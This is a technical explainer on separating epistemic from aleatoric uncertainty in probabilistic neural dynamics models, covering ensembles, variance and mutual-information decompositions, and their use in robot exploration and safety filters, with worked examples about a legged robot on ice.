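# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in neural dynamics models

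## What a dynamics model can be uncertain about

A neural dynamics model is a neural network that predicts how a system will respond to an action. Its inputs are the system's current state (for a legged robot, the positions and speeds of the body and joints) and an action, such as a set of motor torques. Its output is a probability distribution over the next state, usually a fraction of a second later. Engineers train it on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A controller can then use the trained model to compare plans before carrying one out, and a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward, can practise on the model's predictions instead of on the real machine.

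Those predictions are subject to two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, given the state that the model observes. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the system's true dynamics, because there is too little training data or the model fits it badly. More data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data of the same kind does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

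A common way to write down the true system, and the one that Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) use in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

s′ = μ(s, a) + L(s, a) w

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The function μ gives the average outcome. The term w is process noise, a fresh random draw at every step from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one in each dimension. L scales that draw, so that the noise has covariance Σ = LLᵀ; with a single state variable, L is simply the standard deviation. Because L depends on s and a, the noise can be larger in some situations than in others, a property called heteroscedasticity.

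For a robot crossing a yard with patches of ice, μ gives how far the body moves on average for a given stride, and L gives how much that distance varies between attempts. L might be a few millimetres on dry concrete and several centimetres on ice. The network has to learn both functions and can be wrong about either, so epistemic uncertainty includes uncertainty about how noisy the system is.

The normal distribution is convenient, but it allows arbitrarily large shocks, if very rarely, so no finite safety margin covers all of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters, which check each proposed action against a model and replace it if it could lead to a violation. Because this check needs a worst case, the paper keeps the equation but restricts w to a ball of fixed size.

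### What more data can remove

The usual way to tell the two uncertainties apart is to ask what happens to each as data accumulate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) write that epistemic uncertainty should vanish in the limit of infinite data. Suppose the robot repeats one stride from one spot on the ice, and the distance it slides varies with a standard deviation of 4 cm. After four attempts, the average slide is uncertain by about 2 cm (4 divided by the square root of 4), and after a hundred, by about 0.4 cm. Even after a million attempts, the next slide will still differ from the average by about 4 cm.

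Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they can look up the word in a dictionary and have no way to find out the result of the toss in advance.

Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small example. A hidden fair coin fixes the correct answer at one input, but all the training data come from a different input, where the answers don't depend on the coin. No amount of that training data reduces the uncertainty at the first input, while a single observation there removes all of it. The uncertainty is not noise, since anyone who knew the hidden coin would predict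 perfectly, yet it fails the textbook test of being reducible with more data.

A million more strides on concrete would teach a robot next to nothing about ice. Young also treats the less extreme case, in which a small fraction of the samples does come from the informative place. The number of samples needed is then inversely proportional to that fraction. If one stride in ten thousand lands on ice, a thousand extra strides would teach the robot almost nothing about ice. Young accepts that the conflict disappears if "reducible" in the definition is read as "reducible by some data, from somewhere". But many methods in practice assume more samples of the same kind. The difference matters for a robot that chooses where to go next, because the choice determines which data it gets.

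### Sensors and model classes move the line

Ice that the robot cannot see looks like noise. Suppose that 30% of the yard is icy and that a stride slides an average of 10 cm on ice and 0 cm on firm ground, with a standard deviation of 1 cm on either surface. If a model's inputs carry no information about the surface, its best prediction is an average slide of 3 cm with a standard deviation of about 4.7 cm. More data of the same kind will make both estimates more precise but won't reduce the standard deviation. By the test above, nearly all of this uncertainty is aleatoric.

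If we add a sensor that measures friction under the foot, the best possible prediction has a standard deviation of 1 cm, because the readings can in principle identify the surface. The network can't make that prediction yet, because the old recordings contain no friction readings and it has to learn from new ones how sliding depends on friction. The variation between surfaces, which had been noise, is now learnable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an example of two overlapping classes that separate once a second feature is available to show that extra inputs tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because fitting a model with more inputs takes more data.

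Ewen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *You've Got to Feel It To Believe It*, tried something close to this on a real four-legged robot. The robot's planner switched from a dynamic gait to a more stable static one whenever the expected coefficient of friction was 0.25 or less. In three runs that relied on the camera, the vision system labelled the ice as concrete or snow, and the robot kept the dynamic gait and fell every time. In three more runs, the robot first measured the friction of the ground ahead with a force sensor on its arm. Readings of 0.139 and 0.156 triggered the static gait, and the robot crossed the ice both times. In the last run, the arm was badly placed, the reading was 0.628, and the robot slipped.

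Six runs are few, and Ewen and colleagues do not describe them in terms of the two uncertainties. It isn't obvious how to do so. If camera images cannot distinguish that ice from snow, the surface was a source of noise to a vision-only system, but if a better-trained classifier would have told them apart, the failure was epistemic. The misplaced arm also shows that a new sensor brings its own errors.

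Engineers faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. On this view, the label depends partly on what the modeller can do. Some uncertainty may still be irreducible for every modeller. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates noise that a richer model could resolve by tracking more hidden variables from randomness such as radioactive decay, which physical law makes irreducible under any model. Much of what a walking robot encounters as noise, including unseen ice, is resolvable.

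Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors caused by the model class, the set of functions that training can choose from. A straight line fitted to a curved response will have systematic errors however much data it gets. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes two schools of thought. One counts all error that remains after the best fit within the class as aleatoric. The other counts only what no model could predict from the available inputs as aleatoric, so the line's systematic errors are epistemic. The second convention is better for dynamics models because, under the first, replacing a small network with a large one would change the randomness attributed to the yard even though the yard stayed the same. The second also matches the definitions given at the start.

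Hüllermeier and Waegeman also treat the misfit of a model class as epistemic. They add that misfit nearly disappears for very flexible classes such as deep networks, but that uncertainty about which function in the class is right remains and can be large when data are sparse. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore has a definite meaning once the inputs are fixed and misfit counts as epistemic, though estimating the two parts is a separate problem.

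### How networks represent the two

The simplest probabilistic dynamics model is a single network with two outputs for each state variable, a mean m and a variance v. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, summed over the recorded transitions:

(s′ − m)² / v + log v

The first term penalises prediction errors, but less so when v is large. The second term stops the network from making v large everywhere. Over a group of similar transitions, the sum is smallest when v equals the average squared error. Where data are plentiful and the mean is accurate, v therefore settles at the variance of the noise.

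This output doesn't indicate how many transitions it is based on, so a value of v learned from twenty strides looks the same as one learned from twenty thousand. The problem is worse far from the training data, where no term in the sum constrains v. Chua and colleagues warn that the variance takes arbitrary values there. The network could predict a tiny variance for a surface it has no data on.

A single output distribution cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, whatever its form. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with a coin. If you know that the coin is fair, the probability of heads is one half. If you know nothing about the coin and consider every degree of bias equally likely, averaging over the possibilities also gives one half. The predictions are the same, and the two cases differ only in the spread of biases you consider possible.

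A probabilistic ensemble consists of several separately trained networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance. Chua and colleagues, who popularized the design for learned dynamics, found five networks sufficient in all their experiments. Each network trains on its own sample of the transitions, drawn at random with replacement, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. The networks end up with similar means where the data are dense, but their means tend to diverge where sparse data constrain them little. Each network's variance output represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the mean predictions across networks, known as *disagreement*, serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of networks without variance outputs can show disagreement but cannot represent noise, which is the opposite of the single network's limitation.

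The design became popular because it performed well. On half-cheetah, a simulated running task, Chua and colleagues used it to match the final performance of Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that learns without a dynamics model, with an eighth of the data. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) still single it out as a particularly successful architecture in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*. A common way to predict with it is to pick an ensemble member at random at each step, which amounts to averaging the members' distributions. That average mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty again, so separating them requires looking at the members individually.

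A Bayesian neural network arrives at a similar place from probability theory. In place of a single value for each weight, it has a probability distribution over all the weights θ. Training starts from a prior distribution p(θ) and applies Bayes' rule to the data D:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ)

The recorded transitions shift probability toward weights that make those transitions likely. Each set of weights drawn from the resulting distribution gives a complete network with a mean and a variance output, and repeated draws serve as ensemble members. As more data are collected, the distribution narrows and the draws agree more closely, while their variance outputs stay near the true noise level.

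Calculating this distribution accurately for a large network takes a lot of computing power, so in practice people approximate it. One popular approximation is dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's units at each prediction. Chua and colleagues preferred ensembles mainly for their simplicity, since they add no further settings to tune. The candidates from any of these methods can all be wrong in the same direction, and then comparing them won't help detect the error.

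### Why exploration needs the split

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about a system by acting in it without causing damage. An exploring agent should gather data where its model is poor, and prediction error, the obvious signal, is a bad guide to where that is. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the difficulty to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal to reward an agent in proportion to its model's error. Such an agent would stay in front of a television showing white noise, because the next frame never becomes predictable and so the reward never fades. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this failure as mistaking aleatoric uncertainty for epistemic uncertainty. A robot rewarded this way could stay on the most erratic patch of ice, falling repeatedly and learning very little.

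Noise is a reason for caution even when more data cannot reduce it. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) built a simulated maze in which an agent must cross lava by one of three bridges. The longest has walls. A shorter one has no walls and is dangerous mainly to an agent that has not yet learned to steer. The shortest is exposed to random side winds that can blow the agent off, and no amount of data will make the gusts predictable. Their planner gives a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, but its safety constraint counts both because falling into the lava is equally harmful in either case.

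## Splitting the variance of an ensemble's prediction

A planner that seeks out epistemic uncertainty and avoids aleatoric uncertainty needs a separate number for each. With a probabilistic ensemble, the usual way to get them is to split the variance of the combined prediction. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) presents this as how the two uncertainties are separated in regression, the prediction of continuous quantities such as a robot's next position.

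### The law of total variance

An ensemble of M networks predicts one state variable, such as the robot's forward position after a stride. Network i predicts a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ. To combine the predictions, we pick a network at random and draw the next state s′ from its distribution. The combined prediction has mean m̄, the average of the networks' means.

The variance of the combined prediction is the average squared distance between s′ and m̄. If the draw came from network i, that distance has two parts:

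s′ − m̄ = (s′ − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m̄)

Now square both sides and average over the draws. The first part squared averages to vᵢ, the second is a fixed number, and the cross term averages to zero because s′ has mean mᵢ. That leaves vᵢ + (mᵢ − m̄)² for network i. Averaging over all the networks gives the law of total variance:

total variance = (1/M) ∑ vᵢ + (1/M) ∑ (mᵢ − m̄)²

The first term, the average of the predicted variances, is the aleatoric estimate. The second, the variance of the predicted means, is the disagreement between ensemble members and serves as the epistemic estimate. The derivation doesn't require normal distributions. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) applies the same law to Bayesian neural networks, averaging over weights drawn from the posterior distribution.

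Suppose five networks predict means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8, each with a variance of 0.04. The average of the means is 1.0. The squared deviations from it are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.02. So the aleatoric estimate is 0.04, the epistemic estimate is 0.02 and the total is 0.06. Depeweg and colleagues point out that square roots can be easier to read, since variances are in squared units. But the aleatoric and epistemic standard deviations, here 0.20 and 0.14, don't sum to the total standard deviation, which is 0.24.

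The law of total variance holds for any set of predictions, good or bad. But its first term, the average of the networks' predicted variances, measures aleatoric uncertainty only if those variances are close to the true noise variance. Its second term, the variance of the networks' predicted means, measures epistemic uncertainty only if the networks differ from each other about as much as the models that are plausible given the data.

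Five networks also give a rough estimate of how much the networks in a larger set would disagree. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, the standard correction when estimating a variance from a sample, raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.025. If the five means are independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for that distribution's variance runs from about 0.009 to 0.21. A safety rule that triggers at a fixed level of disagreement could therefore trigger for one ensemble but not for another that differs only in its random seeds.

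### Several state dimensions

A robot's state has many dimensions, so each network predicts a vector of means mᵢ and a covariance matrix Cᵢ. The law keeps its form, with an outer product in place of the square:

C = (1/M) ∑ Cᵢ + (1/M) ∑ (mᵢ − m̄)(mᵢ − m̄)ᵀ

The diagonal entries repeat the one-dimensional formula for each state variable. The other entries show whether errors in different variables are correlated. Suppose the five means above are positions in metres, and the same networks predict speeds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3 metres per second, in the same order. Every entry of the disagreement matrix is then 0.02. If the robot coasts for one second, its new position is the sum of the two variables, and the epistemic variance of that sum is 0.02 + 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.08. Using only the diagonal entries would give 0.04, half the correct variance.

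The deviations of M networks from their average span at most M − 1 directions, so the epistemic covariance matrix must have zero variance in some directions whenever the state has M or more dimensions. With five networks and a twelve-dimensional state, the epistemic variance is exactly zero in at least eight independent directions, however little data there is. These zeros result from the number of networks and don't measure how well the model has learned the system.

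*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (Sharma and Precup, 2026) uses the matrix form in a reinforcement-learning agent. It replaces the ensemble's mixture of distributions with a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, which lets the agent calculate an action's expected value without random sampling. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation* (Nayak and Eskandarian, 2025) does the same with three networks that forecast where pedestrians will walk, and its planner uses the total variance to decide how much room to leave.

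Replacing the networks' separate predictions with a single normal distribution preserves the variance but not the shape. If three networks predict no slide on a patch, as if it were firm ground, and two predict a slide of 10 cm, as if it were ice, the single distribution is centred on 4 cm, which none of them predicts. Other methods give more weight to networks with small variances, or compute a separate trajectory for each network. The choice of method matters more once predictions are fed back into the model.

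### Where the disagreement comes from

For several dimensions, the training loss given earlier, known as the Gaussian likelihood loss, becomes

(s′ − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s′ − m) + log det C

summed over the recorded transitions. The loss produces the variance outputs, and so the aleatoric estimate, but it creates no disagreement by itself. Two networks with the same starting weights, the same data and the same order of training would end up identical. (The loss also has faults of its own, which can distort both outputs.)

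The networks in an ensemble disagree partly because each starts from different random weights and usually processes the data in a different order. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) argues that training from different starting points leads to solutions that represent different functions, whereas popular approximations to Bayesian neural networks tend to stay around a single solution.

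The other source is the resampling of the training data, known as the bootstrap. With N draws from N transitions, a given transition is left out with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N, so each network trains on about 63% of the distinct transitions. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), the paper that popularized neural-network ensembles for uncertainty, skipped this step because networks usually do better with more data, and random initialization and shuffling were sufficient for good performance. Chua and colleagues kept the resampling for their dynamics models. Sharma and Precup resample too, but from a small batch at every update, so a network can still train later on a transition it missed.

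Resampling matters because of a part of epistemic uncertainty that initialization can't show. Suppose that the recorded strides on one patch happened to slide further than average. Every network trained on that record will predict too long a slide, and their agreement will hide the error. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, write the error of network i as a shared part, due to the random data, plus an individual part, due to random training. If the variances of these parts are σ²_data and σ²_train, the average prediction of M networks has variance

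σ²_data + σ²_train / M

Adding networks shrinks only the second term. The disagreement among networks trained on the same data estimates σ²_train and does not include σ²_data.

To measure how much is missing, Sluijterman and colleagues built regression problems with a known answer. They fitted random forests to standard data sets, treated the fitted forests as the truth, and generated new data from them with added noise. They then trained 50 networks on one data set and 50 more on a fresh data set each. In the four cases with listed figures, the variance of the first group's predictions was between about half and just under two-thirds of the second group's. On a larger protein data set, most of the variance came from the random draw of data when there were fewer than 5,000 examples.

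Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a more favourable conclusion for ensembles that skip resampling. They ran a similar comparison on four classification tasks, measuring disagreement by entropy rather than variance. The disagreement due to resampling was on average 11% as large as that due to random training on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. It was 30% as large on ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles, and 66% on a medical task with only 900 training images. They conclude that ordinary ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, and suggest that training more networks may reduce it more effectively than collecting more data.

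In both results, the data part matters more when data are scarce, so they conflict less than they seem to. A robot's dynamics model is a regression model, often a small network, and early in exploration it may have only a few thousand transitions to train on. This is closer to the cases Sluijterman and colleagues studied, which is a good reason to resample. However, plain resampling often raised the prediction error by around 20% in their experiments. They avoid this by training each network on all the data, then repeating the last 30% of its training on outcomes simulated from its own predictions, and using the change to estimate σ²_data. On seven of eight data sets, the resulting confidence intervals were closer to their intended coverage than those of an ordinary ensemble. Jain and Bates resample more gently, giving every example a random weight and leaving none out.

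Even with both sources present, the size of the disagreement depends on training settings. Young calculates it exactly for a linear model with more weights than data points, trained on noiseless data until it fits them perfectly. At an input x, the variance across networks is

α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the standard deviation of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. The second factor is what one would want from an epistemic estimate, since it is zero where the data determine the answer and grows outside that region. The first is a setting that the engineer chose. Doubling α makes the disagreement four times as large, although the data haven't changed. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same expression with α replaced by τ, the standard deviation that the prior assigns to the true weights, so the ensemble has the right scale only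 if the two happen to match.

Young also constructs a case in which disagreement disappears when it shouldn't. Eight networks trained on many simulated versions of a problem with a hidden coin all learned to give the same uncertain prediction at an input where the available data could not determine the answer. An entropy-based measure of their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. A dynamics ensemble trained once on one data set is closer to the linear case. Its disagreement can rank inputs correctly from well known to poorly known, even when the scale is wrong. That may be enough for choosing where to explore next. A safety rule that compares disagreement with a limit in centimetres also needs the right scale, which has to come from another source, such as errors on held-out transitions.

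### Disagreement about the noise

The epistemic term depends only on the means, so it does not measure disagreement about the variances. Suppose five networks all predict a mean of 1.0, with variances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08. The aleatoric estimate is 0.04, as in the earlier example, and the epistemic estimate is zero. The split would be the same if all five had predicted a variance of 0.04.

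The two ensembles represent very different states of knowledge. If the yard ends in a drop half a metre beyond the predicted position, the network with the smallest variance predicts a less than one in a million chance of going over, and the one with the largest predicts about a 4% chance. Data from more strides would show which is right, so this uncertainty is epistemic by the definition used here, but the formula's epistemic term includes none of it.

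In *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) propose that an epistemic measure should be zero only when the candidate models agree on every parameter of the predicted distribution, and they prove that the variance of the means fails this condition. They still find much in favour of the variance split. Neither term can be negative, and for normal distributions, shifting every model's parameters by the same amount leaves the epistemic term unchanged. An engineer who uses the split can also check how much the predicted variances differ across models, which the epistemic term leaves out.

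### Why noisier regions keep more epistemic uncertainty

Exact Bayesian inference would remove the dependence on random seeds and starting weights. But the variance of the means would still leave out uncertainty about the noise, and it would still depend on how large the noise is.

Suppose that a robot repeats one action from one state n times and records the outcomes y₁, …, yₙ. The noise variance σ² is known and the average outcome μ is not. With a flat prior, which treats all values of μ as equally plausible beforehand, the posterior is proportional to the probability of the data:

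p(μ | D) ∝ exp( −∑ (yᵢ − μ)² / 2σ² )

If ȳ is the average of the recorded outcomes, the sum equals ∑ (yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(μ − ȳ)². The first part does not involve μ and drops out, leaving

p(μ | D) ∝ exp( −n(μ − ȳ)² / 2σ² )

This is a normal distribution with mean ȳ and variance σ²/n. By the law of total variance, the prediction for the next outcome has variance σ² + σ²/n, where σ² is aleatoric and σ²/n is epistemic.

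| Noise σ | Samples n | Aleatoric variance σ² | Epistemic variance σ²/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 250 | 1 | 0.004 |

With ten samples in each region, the noisier region has 25 times as much epistemic variance as the quieter one. It needs 250 samples to reach the variance that the quieter one has with ten.

The epistemic estimate is correctly higher in the noisy region, because ten noisy samples leave the average less well known. The difference does not mean that noise has been miscounted as epistemic uncertainty. If a thousand robots each recorded ten outcomes in the noisy region, their averages would scatter around the true value with a variance of 0.1, compared with 0.004 in the quiet region. An estimate equal in both regions would therefore be wrong in at least one of them.

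The result also holds when σ² is unknown. In a standard Bayesian model with unknown mean and variance, Bülte and colleagues show that the epistemic variance is again the aleatoric variance divided by a single number, which acts as a count of the samples behind the mean. The five networks in the first example have an epistemic variance of 0.02 and an aleatoric variance of 0.04, so this number is 2, and the networks disagree as much as we would expect from two samples.

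For large models, the same rate holds under stronger assumptions. Jain and Bates prove that an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/n if the model class contains the truth and the data can identify the weights. They admit that these conditions are doubtful for deep networks. In practice, Sluijterman and colleagues observed that the variance due to random data fell more slowly, at a rate closer to 1/√n. At that rate, cutting the epistemic variance from 0.1 to 0.004 would take 6,250 samples.

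Some regions need more data because their dynamics are harder to learn, not only because they are noisy. Depeweg and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network on 7,500 random transitions from "wet-chicken", a simulation of a canoeist near a waterfall. Going over the edge sends the canoeist back to the start, while at the opposite end of the river the canoe bounces off the boundary. Data were scarcest in one corner at the opposite end, but epistemic uncertainty, measured by entropy, was highest in a corner by the waterfall, where the abrupt reset makes the dynamics harder to learn. A record of where the robot has been is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

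An agent rewarded for disagreement can still spend a long time in front of a noisy television, and it stays longer if the screen is noisier. Its reward fades as σ²/n, whereas an agent rewarded for squared prediction error keeps receiving about σ². A robot exploring erratic ice may fall each time it collects one of these extra samples.

The dependence on noise also affects how to test an ensemble. If an experimenter makes the noise five times larger without changing the amount of data, disagreement should rise 25-fold in the simple case above. Disagreement that stayed constant would suggest a problem with the ensemble.

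## Splitting entropy with mutual information

The variance of an ensemble's mean predictions leaves out the members' disagreement about the noise. The other standard split includes it by using entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) describes the entropy split as one of the most influential frameworks in the field. The split has also drawn much criticism, mostly from people who work on classification, and only some of it applies to a robot's continuous states.

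### Entropy

Entropy is the average surprise at an outcome, where an outcome of probability p has a surprise of −ln p. For a list of possible outcomes,

H = −∑ p ln p

Entropy is in nats when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

A robot's next state is continuous, so an integral over the probability density replaces the sum. For a normal distribution with variance v, the result is

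H = ½ ln(2πe v)

The mean doesn't appear, and doubling the standard deviation adds 0.69 nats.

The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and it depends on the units. In the earlier example, five networks predict means of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 metres, each with a variance of 0.04. Each prediction has an entropy of −0.19 nats in metres and 4.41 nats in centimetres. Neither number means much by itself, but changing the units adds the same amount to every entropy, so differences between entropies stay the same.

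### The decomposition

Let p(θ) be the probability of the weights θ given the data so far. For an ensemble of M networks, it puts probability 1/M on each one. To make a prediction from a fixed state and action, we draw θ and then draw s′ from that network's prediction p(s′ | θ). Averaging over θ gives the combined prediction p(s′). Now compare the two:

ln [ p(s′ | θ) / p(s′) ] = ln p(s′ | θ) − ln p(s′)

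Average both sides over the draws of θ and s′. The term ln p(s′ | θ) averages to minus the expected entropy of a single network's prediction, and −ln p(s′) averages to the entropy of the combined prediction. The average of the left-hand side is the mutual information between the next state and the weights, I(s′; θ). Rearranging gives

H(s′) = E[ H(s′ | θ) ] + I(s′; θ)

Total entropy is the expected entropy given the weights, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, plus the mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if all the networks predict the same distribution, including its variance.

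The five networks' combined prediction has an entropy of 0.01 nats and each network's prediction has an entropy of −0.19 nats, so the mutual information is 0.20 nats. This epistemic part is larger than the total entropy because the aleatoric part is negative.

### What one more observation would teach

By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm can also be written in terms of the weights:

p(s′ | θ) / p(s′) = p(θ | s′) / p(θ)

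The average logarithm of the right-hand side is the entropy of the weights now, minus their expected entropy after one more observation:

I(s′; θ) = H(θ) − E[ H(θ | s′) ]

Mutual information is how much one new transition from this state and action should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Depeweg and colleagues derive the entropy split from this idea, starting with David MacKay's 1992 proposal to collect whichever data would shrink the posterior most. Computing the reduction directly would require updating a distribution over thousands of weights for every possible outcome, but the decomposition needs only the entropies of predictions about the next state.

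We can check this on the robot that repeats one action n times with known noise variance σ². Its uncertainty about the average outcome has variance σ²/n now and σ²/(n + 1) after one more attempt, so the entropy shrinks by

½ ln( (σ²/n) / (σ²/(n + 1)) ) = ½ ln(1 + 1/n)

The other calculation subtracts the entropy of the noise from the entropy of the next outcome, which has variance σ² + σ²/n. It gives the same answer, and σ² cancels in both calculations.

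| Noise σ | Samples n | Epistemic variance σ²/n | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

After ten samples, the noisy and quiet regions differ 25-fold in epistemic variance but have the same mutual information. The variance is the right measure of how far the predicted average could be from the truth, which matters if, for example, the yard ends in a drop, while mutual information is the right measure of how much the next observation would add to what is already known.

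Even for exploration, the choice depends on the goal. An eleventh sample reduces the epistemic variance by 0.009 in the noisy region and by less than 0.0004 in the quiet one, so an agent that wants to cut its squared prediction error should sample the noisy region. An agent rewarded for mutual information would have no preference between the two. Its reward for watching a noisy television would also shrink as roughly 1/(2n), regardless of how noisy the screen is.

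### Estimating it for continuous states

The expected entropy of the networks is easy to compute because each network predicts a normal distribution. The combined prediction is a mixture of normal distributions, and its entropy has no known formula. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, point out that random sampling gives an unbiased estimate but takes too much computation for most optimization problems, where every change of parameters requires a new estimate. The same problem arises when a robot compares hundreds of plans, because each plan requires new estimates.

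Depeweg and colleagues draw many next states from the combined prediction and many from each set of weights, then estimate each entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples. If a typical sample lies close to its nearest neighbour, the density is high and the entropy is low. They warn that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Subtracting one entropy from the other adds to the difficulty. If the noise variance in the five-network example were 1, the mutual information would be 0.01 nats, the difference between entropies of about 1.43 and 1.42. An error of 1% in either entropy would be larger than this difference.

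A faster method replaces the mixture with a single normal distribution with the same variance. If vᵢ is the variance that network i predicts, the estimate is

½ ln(total variance) − (1/M) ∑ ½ ln vᵢ

A normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so this moment-matched value is an upper bound. When every network predicts the same variance v, the bound is ½ ln(1 + disagreement/v). For the five networks, it is ½ ln(1 + 0.02/0.04), or 0.20 nats. Their mixture is so close to normal that the exact value also rounds to 0.20.

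With several state variables, determinants of the covariance matrices replace the variances. Suppose the five networks also predict speeds that rise and fall with their predicted positions, as in the earlier example, and that the noise is independent with variance 0.04 in each variable. The moment-matched mutual information for the pair is 0.35 nats. Adding the two variables' separate values would give 0.41 nats, because this counts the shared disagreement twice. Mutual information also doesn't require an engineer to decide how to weigh metres against metres per second, as adding variances does.

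Another approach replaces Shannon entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln ∫ p(s′)² ds′, which has a closed-form expression for mixtures of normal distributions. Subtracting the average Rényi entropy of the individual predictions from that of the mixture gives the Jensen–Rényi divergence. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) uses this divergence to choose where an agent with an ensemble of dynamics models should explore. *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics* (2023) adds it to a controller's objective, so that the controller balances gathering information against performing the task well.

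However, the Jensen–Rényi divergence lacks some of the guarantees of mutual information, such as never being negative. If two networks predict the same mean with variances of 0.01 and 10, the divergence is −0.45, even though the networks disagree. The table compares the measures on four sets of predictions from five networks. Mutual information and its two substitutes are in nats.

| Predictions | Disagreement (m²) | Mutual information | Moment-matched | Jensen–Rényi |
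|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means from 0.8 to 1.2 m, noise variance 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Same means, noise variance 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Equal means, noise variances from 0.01 to 0.08 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Three slides of 0 cm and two of 10 cm, noise 1 cm | 0.0024 | 0.67 | 1.61 | 0.65 |

Mutual information detects the case in the third row, which the variance split misses entirely. Detecting it may not help an agent explore, though. *Model-Based Active Exploration* warns that in a noise-free environment, an agent could waste effort getting its networks to agree on tiny predicted variances.

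In the last row, the networks are split over whether the patch is ice. Disagreement is about an eighth of its value in the first row, because the predictions are only 10 cm apart. But mutual information is more than three times as high as in the first row, because a single stride would show whether the patch is ice. The moment-matched value is more than twice the correct one, because a single broad normal distribution approximates two narrow peaks poorly.

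Kolchinsky and Tracey offer bounds that work well in exactly this situation. Both have the form

−(1/M) ∑ᵢ ln [ (1/M) ∑ⱼ exp(−Dᵢⱼ) ]

where Dᵢⱼ is a distance between the predictions of networks i and j. One standard distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives an upper bound on the mutual information, and another, the Bhattacharyya distance, gives a lower bound. For the ice example, both bounds are 0.67. For the first row, where the predictions overlap heavily, they are 0.12 and 0.38, and the moment-matched value is much better. The pairwise bounds suit an ensemble that has split into distinct camps, and moment matching suits one whose predictions overlap.

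The number of networks also limits the mutual information. An observation can at most reveal which of the M networks is right, which provides ln M nats of information if the networks are equally weighted. Five networks therefore give at most 1.61 nats, whatever the dimension of the state. Suppose the two networks in the last row predicted a slide of 1 m instead of 10 cm. Disagreement would rise a hundredfold, but the mutual information would stay at 0.67 nats because the predictions already had almost no overlap. (The moment-matched value would rise to 3.9, well above the maximum.) A safety rule based on mutual information therefore can't distinguish a disagreement of centimetres from one of metres when the noise is small compared with both.

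### Active-learning experiments

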